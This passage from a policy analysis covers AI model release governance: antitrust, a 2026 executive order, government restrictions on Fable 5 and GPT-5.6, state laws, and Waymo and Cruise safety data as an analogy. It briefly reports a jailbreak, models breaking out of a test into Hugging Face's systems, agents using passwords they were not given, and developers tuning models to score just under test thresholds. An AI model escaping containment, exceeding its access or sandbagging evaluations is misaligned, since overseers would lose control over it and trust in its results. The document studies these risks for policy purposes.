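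The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust specialists for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) whether AI companies should get a formal blanket exemption from antitrust law for joint safety work. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that companies already have more room for this work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

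Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies could use the same private meetings to agree on prices or keep out smaller competitors. But the Justice Department's guidance, which tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan, doesn't stop customers from suing, so it would not have prevented the September case. A narrow statute could block such suits, but only over agreements that a regulator has approved in advance, published and limited in time. It would apply only in the United States, and Amodei's proposal has no obvious counterpart in Europe, where, as Constantin points out, the companies have nobody to ask.

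Conditional promises also carry some legal risk. In 2006, the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a public call with analysts to invite its main rival to end a price war, and Valassis settled. A chief executive who announces "we will wait if you wait" could seem to be making a similar invitation. A promise that depends on a rival's safeguards, like the second one in Anthropic's appendix, probably carries less legal risk than one that depends on a rival's release date.

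### The executive order of 2 June

A government can require what competitors may not agree to among themselves. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of models with advanced hacking abilities, but made the review voluntary.

For the review, agencies develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", which it works with officials to choose. These partners get the model early, so the public might wait longer than 30 days. The order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory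 licence or permit for releasing a model.

According to the law firm Steptoe, an earlier, stricter draft reportedly contained a mandatory 90-day review, and the White House withdrew it in May after industry leaders objected. The government was already testing models by then. In early May, NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, announced wider agreements with developers, who often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none for testing. The June order added a standard review period and gave the government a say in who gets a model first.

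Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that officials finished the details of the framework for testing AI models by early August, after three laboratories had commented on a draft. Officials had still not published them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers worry that rules written in private will entrench the large companies.

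The government has a good reason to keep the tests secret, because developers could train a model to score just below a published threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines or the rules for choosing partners. Secrecy also limits how far the standard can spread, since a company that wasn't consulted can't adopt a rule it hasn't seen.

### Two interventions in one month

The government restricted models from both Anthropic and OpenAI in June, before it had finished the review procedure.

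| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government acted | 12 June, three days after release | By 25 June, before release |
| Form | Export-control order | Request |
| Reported concern | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | Hacking ability like that of Mythos |
| Customers with access | None | About 20 approved companies |
| End of the restriction | 30 June | 9 July |

Anthropic received its order at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday. The letter barred access by foreign nationals but gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, apparently the one Amazon's researchers had found.

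Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block an unsafe release, but objected that officials had not followed an open process based on technical facts. It added that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release one, because every company's safeguards have such gaps.

The objection about process is strong because a developer can't meet a standard that nobody has stated, and Anthropic had worked with the government on testing the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic also said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, the order took a tool from defenders while attackers could still use other models to find those flaws.

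When officials first hear of a jailbreak, they can't know how far it reaches, so a suspension of a few days while they investigated would have been easier to defend than one of 18 days. Export law was also poorly suited to the problem, because it sorts users by nationality rather than by what they might do. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation and told developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

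Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview to around 20 government-approved companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

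OpenAI's own rules did not require this limit. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the model had not reached the Critical level, and argued that government-controlled access should not become the long-term default because it keeps good tools from users and defenders. OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but the government had shut down a competitor's models two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had reason to think refusing would be risky.

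Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI, which planned the general release for 9 July. OpenAI used the 13-day delay for more testing and probably lost few customers to Anthropic, whose best models were offline for the first few days of it.

The request was the better intervention because it came before anyone depended on the model, left some defenders with access, and ended soon after the tests did. But officials were asking what outsiders might do with the model, and a review before release doesn't cover what a model does inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke out of an OpenAI test and into Hugging Face's systems at about the time of the launch.

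Both episodes also had a lasting effect on Anthropic's dealings with the government. The Decoder reports that when Fable 5 returned, the company made several commitments on closer oversight and began round-the-clock monitoring of the channels people use to report jailbreaks. These measures may be sensible, but they came out of a negotiation with one company, so they don't bind its rivals.

### An accord with deadlines

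On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check that the controls work, and have a board committee review the results. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball described this as a continuation of self-regulation. The commitment leaves open the possibility that these steps will later become law.

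The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed to some in early December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to hold the first meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

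The accord goes further than what the industry had agreed to before, and its deadlines let outsiders see who has missed one. But each company writes its own minimum standards, so auditors could approve a different level of caution at each of the six. Some signatories were already doing more than the accord requires. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, which the accord would not have required it to do.

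*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes critics who wanted binding rules. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the competitive race would reduce the risks. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

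Trump was equally reluctant about an international agreement. The United States and China had agreed the previous week on a channel for handling AI incidents, but he said he hadn't wanted to do anything with China because America was ahead. The channel could help after an accident, but it doesn't limit when Z.ai or Moonshot can publish new weights.

### What the state laws require

Three states have gone further than the federal government by making some duties compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties.

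| Law | In force from | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

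New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company that earns billions each quarter, the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach before a company may release it. California's comes closest to regulating release, because it requires developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they deploy it. Publishing a safety document as late as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably break that law. But a company can still release a model on the same day it publishes an alarming report about it.

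New York nearly set a minimum standard for releasing models. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it, and the final law drops that ban. The ban would have left courts to decide which risks were unreasonable, much as negligence law does, but it would have applied to every large developer that sells models in the state.

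The laws also give companies a reason to promise less, and their lawyers will tend to advise them to do so. California requires a company to comply with the framework it has published. Suppose one company promises four weeks of outside testing and stops after three, while its rival promises nothing and tests for one week. Only the first company has broken the law, though it was more careful.

A modest compulsory minimum would reduce this problem. For example, a legislature could require companies to give outside testers access to a frontier model at least two weeks before general availability, and to publish the testers' findings by release day. Developers could still do more, and those that do would have less to fear from a rival that cuts its tests to three days. The minimum would need an exception for urgent security fixes, and it would not reach a foreign company whose weights people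 can download. But it would bind the companies that compete most closely for American customers, and each of them would be better off by the logic of the two-company game.

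## Judging afterwards whether the caution was right

If a company delays a model and nothing bad happens, it may have prevented a disaster or waited for no reason. In the earlier example, a model has a 2% chance of causing severe harm, and four more weeks of work would cut that to 1%. The chance of avoiding severe harm is therefore 99% with the delay and 98% without it. A year without severe harm is almost equally likely either way, so it gives the board hardly any reason to change its mind about the delay. To detect such a small difference reliably from outcomes alone, researchers would need more than 2,000 releases with the delay and as many without it.

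Outcomes can mislead people about whether caution was right. Harm will sometimes occur even after a company halves the risk, and it usually won't occur after a careless release. The harms OpenAI feared from GPT-2 did not appear in 2019, but that doesn't show that the staged release was unnecessary.

### Three questions and a record

Asking whether caution was right combines three questions, which can have different answers:

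1. Was the decision sound on the evidence the developer had at the time?
2. Did the restriction last as long as the developer planned?
3. Did it change what happened?

A company can have good reasons for a delay and keep to its plan, yet achieve nothing because a rival ships the next day. The fairest basis for praising or blaming the people who decided is whether their reasons were good. The delay's results are more useful for planning the next release, because they help a developer estimate what a similar delay would achieve.

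Outsiders can answer these questions only if the developer wrote down its reasoning before it knew the result. The record should start with a forecast of the harm, covering who might cause it, how likely it is, how much the delay would reduce it and how long the protected window should last. It should also state what will end the restriction. The developer should then log the date of every change and the reason for it, and keep the earlier versions. Waymo (2025), the driverless-taxi company, does something like this for its crash data, explaining changes to the data and methods and linking to older releases. If part of a forecast is too dangerous to publish, the developer can leave a dated copy with an outside evaluator.

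Nobody can score a single forecast of a rare disaster, because a 2% chance is consistent with the disaster happening or not happening. So the record should include predictions that people can check within months. Anthropic made one when it forecast how soon rivals would match Mythos Preview. But it never said how long the restriction should last, so the second question has no clear answer in that case.

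### How Waymo decides that a car is ready

Caution is easier to judge in hindsight with driverless cars than with chatbots, because crashes are common enough to count and investigators usually know which car was involved. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024.

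Waymo reviews its system's readiness before any major change, such as new software, a new city or a new type of vehicle. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's twelve criteria. For one, staff predict how many collisions the cars will have per million miles, at each level of severity, and compare the result with a benchmark based on human drivers. For another, they test the software in dangerous situations that other road users create, and compare its performance with that of a model of a sober, attentive driver. Other criteria cover traffic rules, cybersecurity and cars that stop where they shouldn't. Waymo doesn't combine the results into one score, because it has no reliable way to add up such different risks.

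According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), three groups share the decision to release a system. The person in charge of each evaluation method recommends a target and reports the results. A committee of senior leaders reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves both the targets and the release. Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets before each evaluation so that staff can't choose ones the results already meet. The board also decides how to release the system, including the maximum mileage, how to divide that mileage among cities and how quickly to extend new software to the whole fleet. After the launch, Waymo uses crash data to check whether its predictions were right.

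An AI developer could copy most of this procedure. Its main weakness is that the paper omits the numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues say industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That may be a good reason not to propose a standard for everyone, but Waymo could still publish its own targets. Outsiders know how the company decides, but without the targets they can't check whether a particular release deserved approval.

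### Cruise's faster rollout

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, began charging passengers for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. Waymo could offer only free driverless rides there until regulators approved paid ones in August 2023. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared both companies with Uber's human drivers in the city.

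| Service in San Francisco | Period | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, human drivers | 2020 | 139 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Waymo, free driverless rides | September 2022 to August 2023 | 995,000 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, free driverless rides | March 2022 to August 2023 | 461,000 | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, paid driverless rides | June 2022 to August 2023 | 266,000 | 17 | 63.9 |

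Chen and Shladover warned that the driverless samples were too small to show whether the cars were safer than people. Uber's drivers may also have left out minor crashes, which the driverless companies had to report. These problems matter less when comparing Cruise with Waymo. If both fleets had the same underlying crash rate, chance would produce a gap this wide less than once in 10,000. However, the two fleets may have driven on different streets or at different hours.

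Cruise had published a much more favorable comparison, claiming 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over its first million driverless miles. Its benchmark was one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million, which is more than four times Uber's figure. Chen and Shladover thought the study behind that benchmark might have counted some crashes twice. The two Cruise rows in the table combined come to about 61 crashes per million miles, which is 7% below Cruise's benchmark but almost four times Uber's rate. Whether the cars look slightly safer than human drivers or far more dangerous therefore depends on the baseline.

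On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car's software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise acknowledges that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day. Staff played or tried to play a video of the dragging but did not mention it, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

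California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to KQED, the agency found the cars unsafe and alleged that the company had misrepresented safety data. Cruise took its cars off the road nationwide and recalled its software, and its chief executive left. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 people for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with state regulators. The firm found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but no proof that anyone had intended to deceive them. It examined what Cruise had disclosed and expressly left out whether Cruise's safety processes were sound. Smith (2024) pointed out that GM was also a client of the firm and that the report omits GM's internal discussions. Engineering consultants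 separately analysed why the car had moved, but neither inquiry established whether Cruise should have had so many driverless cars on the road.

One crash, which a human driver started, isn't enough to answer that question either. The earlier crash counts are better evidence that Cruise expanded too fast. Only two of Cruise's 44 crashes in the table involved a reported injury, so anyone waiting for serious harm would have had little warning.

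### 82% fewer injury crashes

Waymo (2026) published a comparison in September covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June. The company's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Crashes with serious injuries or deaths were 95% less frequent.

Waymo made the comparison itself, but outsiders can check much of it. The company takes its crashes from reports it must file with the federal government, and counts them regardless of fault. For the human benchmark, it uses police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the benchmark because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the benchmark would fall to about 2.56, and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

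The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. The second figure was only 35% in San Francisco, and it depends on researchers' judgements about which crashes people would have reported. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, so it is unlikely that Waymo's analytical choices produced its main result.

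The average human driver may still be too low a standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it "way too low" because it includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo replies that it uses this comparison to measure its effect on current road safety, and its readiness review to decide whether the cars are safe enough. So the company has published strong evidence on outcomes but much less on whether each decision to expand was sound.

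The same figures show how much harm too much caution could have done. Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than the benchmark. If the company had waited longer and people had driven ten million of those miles instead, there would have been about 31 more injury crashes. But Waymo could measure this advantage only after driving the miles, and Cruise's early rates were a reason to wait.

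### The freeway ban and the missing mileage

On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three Waymo cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The DMV acted because Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrections, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the Highway 101 incidents and that its cars hit nothing.

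The ban doesn't contradict the 82% figure, because Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets. Driving into a closed lane without hitting anything also wouldn't count as a crash. Low crash rates on surface streets can't show that the cars are ready for freeways, just as good results on one kind of task can't show that an AI model is safe on another.

Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, which the California order didn't require. That was a safety margin, though it came after the regulator had acted. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that it was the second halt to freeway rides that year. The state's restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

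Tesla began its own robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, after the period that IIHS studied. Its crash rate would be the obvious comparison for Waymo's, but IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. Ten crashes would be a poor record over one million miles but a fairly good one over ten million. Companies also don't have to report whether a person was supervising the car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have, but this method can't show which crash more often. The public data therefore can't establish whether Tesla's service is safer than Waymo's.

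Even with full data, comparing Waymo and Cruise would provide only weak evidence that a slow rollout is safer. The companies differed in software, management and funding as well as pace. Waymo may have expanded successfully because its cars were better, and a slower Cruise might have failed anyway. With only two main cases, nobody can separate the effect of pace from the effects of these other differences.

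### What could replace a crash count

The safety of general-purpose AI models is harder to measure than the safety of driving. Their use has no natural unit like the mile, since one request may be for a recipe and the next for a week of programming. They also can't be compared with an ordinary human across all their uses. Criminals usually hide their use of a model, and harms such as spam are spread so thinly that nobody reports them. Catastrophes are even harder to measure. Waymo says that even after 271 million miles, it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths.

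One of Waymo's methods does carry over to AI. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that comparing rates of minor collisions takes far fewer miles than comparing rates of severe ones, because minor collisions are much more common. After 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, Waymo could detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions. AI developers could likewise count small failures, such as an agent using a password it wasn't given, or the unauthorised behaviour that OpenAI staff saw before the Hugging Face breach.

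Several measurements could partly replace crash counts:

| Measurement | What it helps to judge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions per million agent tasks | Whether controls on the model work | Companies that look harder find more |
| Hours outside experts need to break the safeguards | How long the safeguards might delay an attacker | Depends on the experts' skill |
| Serious flaws repaired before an equivalent model is public | Whether defenders used the delay | Some repairs would have happened anyway |
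| Confirmed attacks that used the model | Actual misuse | Misses attackers who hide their tools |
| Predicted and actual dates when rivals caught up | How well the developer forecast the protected window | Depends on the test used |

Outsiders can calculate a developer's failure rate only if it publishes the number of tasks as well as the number of failures. The federal crash database alone can't be used to calculate crash rates, because companies must report crashes but not miles. Legislators who require AI companies to report incidents should ask for usage figures too. They should also define what counts as an incident, or the company with the best monitoring will appear to have the worst record. Small failures are a useful warning only if they share causes with large ones, so researchers would need to check whether they do as evidence accumulates.

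None of these figures directly shows what would have happened without the delay. Waymo faced a similar problem with fatal crashes, so it reconstructed 72 that had happened near Phoenix and tested in simulation whether its software would have avoided them. A developer could run the same kind of test on software flaws that defenders repaired while a model was restricted, as in Project Glasswing. It could count how many of the flaws the withheld model can turn into working attacks on the unrepaired software, then repeat the test with the best model that was public at the time. The difference would estimate how many extra attacks an early release would have made possible, though not how many criminals would have tried them.

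A developer could also measure how much early access helps defenders by admitting some of them at random. If more organisations apply than it can accept, it could give places to essential services first and choose among the rest by lot. Any large difference in how quickly the lottery's winners and losers repaired serious flaws would then probably be due to the model. This would not show how well the restriction keeps attackers from using the model, which is its other purpose. A developer could not run a similar experiment to test that, because it would have to give attackers access.
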